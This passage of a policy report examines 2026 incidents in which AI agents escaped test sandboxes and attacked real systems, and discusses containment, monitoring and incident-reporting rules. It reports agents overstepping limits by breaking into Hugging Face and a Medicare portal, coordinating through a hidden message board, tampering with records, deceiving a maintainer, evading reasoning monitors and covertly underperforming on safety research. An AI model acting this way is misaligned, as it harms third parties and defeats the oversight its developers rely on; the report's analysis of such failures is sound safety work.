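Incidents with these causes may not be rare, because large collections of tasks usually contain some broken ones and developers want models that keep trying. OpenAI can remove the 198 unsolved tasks from its benchmark, but it says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Containment therefore has to work even when an agent has a strong incentive to escape.

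### Unknown flaws or ordinary security

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thinks ordinary security practice could have prevented the incident or reduced the harm. OpenAI's account puts more weight on previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, called zero-days.

OpenAI has a point about the initial escape, because no fix existed for its staff to install, and using an internal copy of public software packages is a normal security measure. Unlike an ordinary test program, the July agents also found new flaws after OpenAI had closed the earlier ones.

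Security engineers routinely plan for unknown flaws by making sure that no single failure can defeat the whole system. Suppose a sandbox has three barriers, each with a 10% chance of failing during a test. If they fail independently, all three will fail in about one test out of 1,000. If all three depend on the same service, a flaw in that service can defeat them together, and the chance that all three fail can be as high as 10%. Artifactory came close to being such a service, because it connected the agents to each other and gave them a route to the internet.

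Much of what followed had little to do with unknown flaws:

- Many runs shared one credential, so OpenAI could not easily limit what each of them did.
- A hacking test continued after staff had linked it to suspicious activity on the internal network.
- Tests resumed two days after responders discovered an administrator-level break-in.
- On 19 July, agents took over a machine by using a Linux flaw that was already public.

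OpenAI's own remedies also support the EFF's argument. The company has removed Artifactory from the environment, put high-risk code in virtual machines and added two separate layers of network controls. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These measures are mostly familiar, apart from monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The EFF's argument is therefore stronger on the length and spread of the incident than on the first escape. Ordinary practice might not have kept every agent inside its container in May, though it should have stopped the tests by early July, before any agent had touched Hugging Face's production systems. But a company that followed its industry's ordinary practice might well have built something like OpenAI's original sandbox, so a rule that requires only customary precautions could require too little.

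### Other models that left their tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the environments connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

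In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

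Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A spot check that might have exposed OpenAI's message board would almost certainly have missed these cases. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. A developer can catch problems this rare only by checking every run automatically, but can prevent them by making sure the connection is closed.

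In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue, and regrets relying so much on what Claude said it believed.

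The models were falsely told that they had no internet access. This may have made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real companies as part of a simulation.

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open in its July test of Mythos 5 and six other models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Thubron adds in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that Mythos 5 left instructions that later agents found and followed, much as OpenAI's agents had done.

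Some of AISI's instructions wrongly suggested that the exercise had no legitimate solution. As at OpenAI, a seemingly impossible task may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task. The behavior also depended on the model. When Anthropic replayed the test from a point before the attack on the software project, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

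The three organisations differed most in how long the activity went unnoticed.

| Tester | How the models reached the internet | Time before the tester knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a shared service | Nine days from the first access to Hugging Face's production systems |
| Anthropic | A connection left open by mistake | About three months for the earliest case found in July; about seven for the January case |
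| AISI | A connection left open on purpose | About three days |

AISI was the fastest, although it also relied partly on luck. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, but an agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, set off a general security alarm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The software developer Willison was most surprised that the agents had run without any network restrictions. AISI had judged this acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It has since decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

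The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that models from Meta also reached outside systems in tests run by Irregular, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the software platform GitHub through a leak in its sandbox. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, however, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often models leave their tests, because the alarms and searches that found them varied in quality. Almost all of them also come from hacking exercises, in which the model is told to attack something. But the underlying tendency extends beyond such exercises, since METR (2026) had separately found that agents facing hard tasks of various kinds routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to.

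### What a containment duty would require

A legal duty to contain models under test would need at least three parts, the first of which is isolation. A high-risk test should have no route to the internet, including indirect routes through shared services, and no channel between runs that are supposed to be separate. The developer can often copy any software packages the agents need into the sandbox before the test begins. Somebody should then check the isolation by trying to get out, since Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environments were closed.

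The second part is independent barriers. The developer would have to show that no single failure, including an undiscovered flaw, could let a model out. OpenAI now designs its research environment assuming that an attacker may compromise any one machine or service. It also plans to have its own models search continuously for weaknesses.

Third, a named person on duty should have the authority to stop a test on suspicion, without first proving that something is wrong, and the technical means to do it quickly. OpenAI's staff could have recommended stopping the run on 27 June but chose not to, and on 19 July stopping took hours. The company is now building tools to halt every test of a particular kind or every copy of a particular agent.

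None of the laws passed so far in the EU, California, New York and Illinois explicitly imposes such a duty for internal tests. The EU's rules come closest, because its Code of Practice covers a model's development as well as its release. The Commission might argue that the broader duty to reduce systemic risks applies to an agent that attacks other companies. But the developer's report on a model is due only around the time of release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack.

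California can enforce any promise a large developer makes in its published framework to test models in isolation, but the state's act sets no minimum standard for that isolation. What happened at Hugging Face was also far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe.

The most direct proposal is Representative Subramanyam's plan to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act. The White House accord has a similar aim but no legal force. A rule that applied only to developers would not cover outside testers such as Irregular, which built the environments in Anthropic's incidents, or AISI, which is a government body. To reach them, the rule would have to cover anyone who runs a highly capable model with its safeguards off, or developers would have to impose the same conditions on outsiders before giving them access. Anthropic has begun to impose such conditions on its testing partners.

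A strictly contained test environment is less like the real world, so it may not show what a model could do with a live internet connection. Strict containment can also slow research, which OpenAI accepted when it tightened its controls. As a compromise, AISI requires testers to justify internet access each time. That seems reasonable for ordinary tasks, but in a hacking test with the filters off, the risk would fall on strangers who never agreed to take part.

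## Monitoring models while they run

Even a well-built sandbox can fail, and most agents work outside one because they need access to real email, code and databases. Developers therefore monitor models as they run, hoping to catch harmful behaviour that the tests missed and the barriers did not stop. There are far too many runs for people to read, so other models do most of the reading.

### From an agent's action to a decision to stop it

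Monitoring usually has five stages:

1. The harness records the run, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, each command and its result.
2. A monitor reads the record. It may be a classifier trained to recognise one kind of content, or a general-purpose model with a description of what to look for. OpenAI's monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive actions and attempts to get around security controls.
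3. The system ranks any alert by severity. Cheating on a coding exercise might wait until morning, while a breach of a critical security boundary pages staff at any hour.
4. A person examines the alert and the record behind it.
5. The reviewer stops the run or lets it continue. In the most serious cases, software may stop it without waiting for a person.

A monitor can read the record during or after a run. AI News describes a version of OpenAI's system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full record of each session and the system assigned a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end. This is quick for a ten-minute session but far too slow if an agent works for three days and does something harmful on the first day.

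A monitor can also check an action before the harness carries it out. OpenAI's auto-review tool has another model examine commands that need special permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. This can prevent damage that a later alert could not undo, such as the loss of a database. But it slows the agent down, every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, and a series of individually harmless steps may get through. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that pre-release tests had not covered. The company added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions in a run before restoring limited access.

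OpenAI's monitoring system worked well on 20 September 2026 until it had to stop a training run. An agent in the run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

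OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through the same part of its network. The monitor had not given all of them the expected severity. In some cases, the agent's requests had left the isolated environment, but OpenAI had misread the alerts as failed attempts because the agent did not get the information it sought.

OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in about two months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

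### What the written reasoning adds

An agent's actions are often ambiguous. On 27 June, an ordinary security tool alerted OpenAI to something scanning its research network for open connections. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan for open connections, so the scan alone could not show whether an agent was doing its task or departing from it.

The chain of thought can make unexpected behavior much clearer. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it was using a leaked access token against a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor that read only the commands would have seen a login with a valid token. Reasoning may also give an earlier warning, because a model often considers an action before taking it. The agent that left the first note for other agents on 12 May had discussed the idea in its reasoning beforehand.

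Investigators need the reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who studied the intrusion, said their work would have been much harder without it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

If an agent writes in its reasoning that it intends to use a stolen password, a reviewer has good reason to stop it. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well, because the agent may have acted on something it did not write down. A monitor therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

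### Why most alerts are false

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer has 10 million runs and one in 100,000 is bad, for a total of 100 bad runs. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless runs.

The share of alerts that are real is

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

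where r is the recall, b the share of runs that are bad and f the false-positive rate. Here it is 90 out of about 10,090, or 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 112 alerts to find one bad run. After a few hundred false alarms, people tend to assume that the next one is false too.

Making the monitor more sensitive does not solve this. If a more sensitive setting raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the developer catches nine more bad runs but gets 90,000 more false alarms.

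A second stage of review helps much more. Suppose a stronger model examines each alert and passes on 95% of the real ones but only 2% of the false ones.

| | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| More sensitive monitor | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| First monitor and second review | About 86 | About 200 | 30% |

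At 15 minutes per alert, people would need about 2,500 hours to review the first monitor's alerts and about 71 hours to review those that remain after the second stage. If the 10 million runs took place in one week, the review would require 63 full-time reviewers without the second stage and two with it.

The second stage cannot recover the ten bad runs that the first one missed, and it discards four or five more. It may also perform worse than its separate test results suggest, because the second model may wrongly flag the same harmless runs as the first. If it flagged half of the first model's false alarms instead of 2%, people would still have to read about 5,000 of them.

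The most careful review is too expensive to use on every run. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits to study the Hugging Face attack, with some 1,300 full transcripts. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for experiments and the transcripts were exceptionally long. At that price, reviewing 10 million runs would cost $3 billion.

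A monitor is more likely to detect misbehaviour when many agents misbehave together. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A poor monitor with only a 10% chance of catching each agent, independently of the others, would almost certainly have caught dozens. In practice the chances are not independent, because a monitor that misses a behaviour in one agent may miss it in all 700.

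### What OpenAI's monitors caught and missed

OpenAI had monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work before July, but not in the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. After investigating, OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents took the first data from a production server on 11 July, so the alert would have come by 10 July.

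This probably overestimates how well the monitors would detect something new, because OpenAI had already used its findings to improve their recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. OpenAI also gave no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many other pages staff would have received that week. A page might not have been enough either, since on-call staff had looked into the alert of 27 June and let the test continue.

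In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's auto-review tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tried it on. OpenAI also says the filters on its customer products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This is weaker evidence, because the agents were assigned to break into software, so the filters would probably have flagged even an agent that followed its instructions perfectly.

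The alert on 20 September is a better test because it came from a new incident while the system was running. The monitor found the problem within about 15 minutes, but it had rated other cases too low, which suggests that it was not reliably this good.

The monitors did much worse at catching the covert underperformance on safety research that OpenAI reported in November 2026. They missed most of the sessions in which researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra's poor work. OpenAI had warned in the model's September system card, quoted by the news publication Transformer, that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

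OpenAI's experiment also shows why reading the reasoning did not help more. IT之家 reports how the gap between safety tasks and otherwise identical capabilities tasks changed as the researchers removed runs from the comparison:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

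A monitor that looked for a stated decision to withhold help would therefore have found the cause of only a small part of the gap. Ethical doubt was much more closely associated with the gap, but it is too common to be a useful warning sign. In OpenAI employees' everyday use of Astra, 7.9% of the reasoning on safety-related tasks expressed such doubt, while only 0.25% of safety requests led to a stated decision to withhold help without telling the user. Even if doubt accompanied every such decision, investigating each doubt would uncover one only about once in 32 attempts.

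OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, suggests that the model finds the tasks questionable but does not want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits this explanation.

A monitor can look for the unauthorized actions that make up a break-in, but poor work consists largely of things the agent did not do. An abandoned solution or an unnecessary precaution may have an innocent explanation, and a monitor can't identify poor work without some estimate of how well the agent could have done the task. OpenAI is developing new monitors for covert underperformance, but its best evidence so far has come from comparing many runs.

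### Where monitoring is weakest

A monitor with 90% recall that covers 95% of runs catches about 86% of the bad ones, provided the uncovered runs are typical. In July they were not, because they included hacking tests with the usual filters off.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Even so, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that several workloads launched by OpenAI's own agents ran unmonitored. A developer's rule also can't cover copies of a model that run on other people's machines.

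OpenAI measures how far a model can change its written reasoning when told to. Reasoning that a model can easily change is a less dependable record of how it reached its answer. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to the Financial Express. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all, so a monitor could have detected them only from the model's actions.

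These results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid monitoring. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious alerts. This could mean that Astra behaved better, or that it was harder to monitor.

The trend continued in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that read both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "very valid" to worry that models could disable or completely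 evade monitors. OpenAI is investigating monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead of its text.

A monitor that reads one run at a time can miss coordination between agents. One agent may save an oddly named file, and another may open it a day later. Each action may look harmless by itself, and only someone who connects the two records can see that the agents are communicating. In the Hugging Face case, the plan was spread over so many agents and messages that even the investigators' data left out a small part of the activity.

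Developers can look for connections by grouping records that involve the same server, password or file. This requires storing records from separate projects together and making someone responsible for all of them. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs.

**Lenient reviewers.** The AI agents that helped Wijk and colleagues with their analysis sometimes played down what they found. In one case they reviewed, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and had given the change an innocuous description. The model that summarised the case did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A follow-up reviewer then suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

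This leniency especially weakens the second stage of review. If both stages run on similar models, they may accept the same excuses and together catch less bad behaviour than the developer would expect from their separate recall figures. Using another developer's model for one stage might help. It might also help to mix in cases with known answers to measure how often the reviewer excuses bad behaviour. People make this kind of mistake too, as OpenAI's misread alerts in September showed, so human review also needs testing.

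### What a monitoring duty could require

None of the frontier AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois specifies how many runs a developer must monitor, how much the monitor must catch or how quickly someone must stop a dangerous run. The EU's Code of Practice mentions monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safety measure. California could enforce OpenAI's 30-minute rule if the company included it in its published framework, but the state's act doesn't require developers to have such a rule.

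The easiest legal requirement to write and to check would be that developers monitor every run in which a highly capable model uses tools, including training runs, tests and anything that an agent launches. OpenAI plans to apply a similar rule to itself. It will require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for each category of workload, and will automatically terminate workloads that fall short. However, a safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. The one for the September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

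Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many bad runs a monitor has missed. In the example with 10 million runs, the monitor missed ten bad ones, so a random check of 1,000 unflagged runs would have about a 0.1% chance of finding any. So the developer has to create bad runs on purpose and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, the true recall for cases of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

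Such a test is weak evidence if the people who tuned the monitor have already seen the cases. A rule could therefore require fresh cases for each new model, along with the false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. It should also require separate figures for different kinds of behaviour. An average over break-ins and covert underperformance might look acceptable even if the monitor misses nearly all of the underperformance. A legal minimum for monitor performance seems feasible for break-ins and data theft, which involve recognisable actions. For covert underperformance, requiring developers to publish what they measure makes more sense for now.

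For the most severe alerts, OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The clock starts only when the system pages the responders. The company aims to send notifications within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. If the alert on 20 September was in the most severe category, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. A written deadline is therefore not enough without regular drills, a working stop mechanism and clear authority to use it.

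A legal deadline should also run from the agent's action, not only from the alert. Otherwise a developer could meet it by using a monitor that rarely raises alerts. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents took hours to spread from one server to the rest. It would be too slow for an agent that deletes a database in seconds, so the rule would have to require a check before any irreversible action.

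OpenAI wants software to stop the most severe cases without waiting for a person, and has told two members of Congress that it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software stops. A developer can restart a training run after losing some time and money, but patients may suffer if the software shuts down an agent that manages a hospital's appointments. For customers' agents, it would often be better to block the particular action or withdraw access to one tool until a person has looked at the alert.

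The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown ability, which helps in an emergency that the company or the government already knows about. In July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and in September its staff knew about the alert but hesitated. The bill probably would not cover either case, because both began in OpenAI's internal training or testing. To cover such cases, Congress would have to extend the bill to internal training and testing and require companies to monitor their models and act on severe alerts.

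## Reporting incidents to authorities and victims

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later. The company took about eight weeks to discover what its agent had done and another four to tell the agency that ran the site. A legal reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a developer learns of an incident.

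A reporting rule has to settle which events count, what starts the clock, who receives the report and what happens to it afterwards.

### Which events count and how soon

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. In AGORA's text, there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
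- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause can apply before serious harm has occurred. Suppose a developer discovers in March that thieves have copied its model's weights. It doesn't have to report the theft to California, because nobody has been injured. In September, the thieves use their copy to attack a hospital, and the attack injures a patient. The developer must now report the theft, but the 15 days begin only when it discovers that the theft led to the injury. It may never discover this, because it can't see how thieves use a stolen copy. If the state had known about the theft in March, it would have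 had six months to warn likely targets.

The injury condition also weakens the act's emergency rule, which gives a developer 24 hours to alert an authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, so the rule does not cover it, however dangerous the model is.

Lawmakers added this limit to address opponents' concerns. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes made for that reason, including one that restricted certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

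The EU's Code of Practice covers the theft of weights whether or not anyone gets hurt. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a different deadline for each kind of serious incident:

| Result of the incident | Days allowed for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 |
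| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The initial report can be incomplete if the developer notes what it doesn't yet know. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

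New York's deadline is shorter than California's. Governor Hochul's office announced that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. A company could delay reporting under this wording by arguing that it only suspected an incident until its investigation ended.

In California, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can too, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals once a year. Under the EU Code, reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

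Neither California's act nor the Code's reporting commitment requires a developer to tell the victim. Privacy laws usually require the organisation that holds people's data to warn them, but it can't do so if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

### The Medicare case

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

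The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal where researchers look up statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

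OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was an old system, separate from Medicare's main one.

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in after the Hugging Face intrusion led it to search billions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

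| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email until agency staff saw it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email until the agency confirmed the flaw | 5 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |

OpenAI attributed the time between finding the flaw and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. The flaw was still there in September, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it.

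The company also had chances to raise the matter in person. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then, the incident had been in OpenAI's internal records for about three weeks.

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public reports security flaws. Researchers normally use that channel to report a weakness they have noticed, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited this one. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, and requiring developers to report faster would not have shortened that delay. Agencies also need a contact point for urgent reports and a procedure for passing them on.

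Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and complained to Altman about the delay and the manner of the notification. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October.

The government also commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. According to Piper Alderman, these include considering mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review itself creates no reporting duty, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes the plan as a duty to report immediately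 when models "go rogue". The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027, but has not yet defined a reportable incident or set a deadline for companies to report one.

### Both cases under each rule

The table below assumes that OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in on 12 August and its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. New York's act was not yet in effect, so its row shows how the act would apply to similar cases.

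| Rule | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Recipient of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Does not count | Counts only under the deception clause; due 4 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Probably does not count | Probably as in California; due 23 July | The state |
| EU Code | Probably not serious enough; otherwise due 17 August | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach; due 25 July | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

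The Medicare break-in does not meet California's test for reportable incidents because it injured nobody, caused far less than a billion dollars in damage and involved no known deception of OpenAI. New York and Illinois modeled their acts on California's, so those acts probably would not cover the break-in either. A European regulator might also question why it should be told about a minor breach in Australia.

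The Hugging Face case is closer. The agents had used a hidden message board and tampered with some of their own records, which looks like deception to get around monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company, or that none of it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act's exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not help OpenAI, because OpenAI's test measured hacking. Under the EU Code, OpenAI could argue that the research model behind most of the attack was never on the market, but the Code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire life cycle.

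None of these deadlines would have helped Hugging Face, because the damaging delay came before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI told the company that same day and published an account the next day. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline could have led to a warning more than three weeks earlier, but only if the rule covered the event and required notice to the victim.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Both cases fit the description of the behaviour, though OpenAI could have disputed whether they gave such evidence.

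### Why a discovery clock discourages looking

Suppose agents from two developers each commit a reportable break-in on 1 June. Developer A searches its records, finds the break-in on 10 June and has to report it to California by 25 June. Developer B does not search its records. If the victim traces the attack to B on 1 December, B has until 16 December to report it. Both developers comply with the law if they report by those dates. If the victim never traces the attack and B never discovers it, B never has to report it.

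A simple comparison of costs shows how strong this incentive can be. Let q be the chance that there is an incident to find, c the cost of searching, L the cost of reporting an incident (such as lost customers), s the chance that an outsider exposes it anyway, and F a penalty for having failed to look. The expected costs are

searching: c + qL

not searching: q × s × (L + F).

In a hypothetical case, a search costs $1 million, the chance of an incident is 50%, a report costs the company $10 million, and outsiders expose one incident in ten. Searching then costs $6 million on average, while not searching costs $0.5 million if there is no penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $110 million to make searching cheaper, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If outsiders exposed half of all incidents, a penalty of about $14 million would be enough.

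The comparison leaves out the benefits of searching, such as the chance to fix a fault before it causes something worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both carried out very large searches that no law required. But they did so after the Hugging Face intrusion had drawn attention to the problem, so this is weak evidence that developers would search regularly without a legal duty.

**A duty to search.** The EU Code already requires developers to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents. Searching these sources might have helped in July, because Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI found the connection. It would not have exposed the Medicare case, which nobody outside OpenAI had noticed.

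A stronger rule would require developers to scan their own records, for example within 30 days of every run in which a model uses tools. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to scan the Medicare run by about 18 July, more than three weeks before the date of its internal record. The size of the recent searches suggests such scans are feasible. Scans can still miss cases, as Anthropic's first search did, but an inspector can check whether a developer ran the scan and test it with planted examples.

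Under a **"should have known" standard**, the reporting deadline would run from when a reasonable developer would have discovered the incident. OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring system would have alerted staff to the Hugging Face attack by 10 July. If the law had required monitoring of that quality, the EU's five-day deadline would have expired on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face's disclosure.

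It is hard to decide what a reasonable developer would have noticed. If regulators judged each company by its own tools, a company with better monitoring would face earlier deadlines, which would discourage it from improving. Regulators would have to apply a common minimum. A developer also can't meet a deadline that it learns of only afterwards, so the standard works better as grounds for a penalty than as a way to set reporting deadlines.

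A reporting deadline can start when a developer suspects an incident, before it has confirmed one. New York's original bill gave developers 72 hours to report after learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The EU Code's wording on suspicion has a similar purpose. In the Medicare case, such a rule would have made it hard to justify spending a month on validation before reporting, but would not have affected the 54 days before validation began.

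California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, and the EU's report must give its start and end dates, but neither list of required contents explicitly includes the date the developer discovered it. If reports included both dates, regulators could more easily see whether a company usually takes days or months to discover incidents.

### OpenAI's voluntary reports

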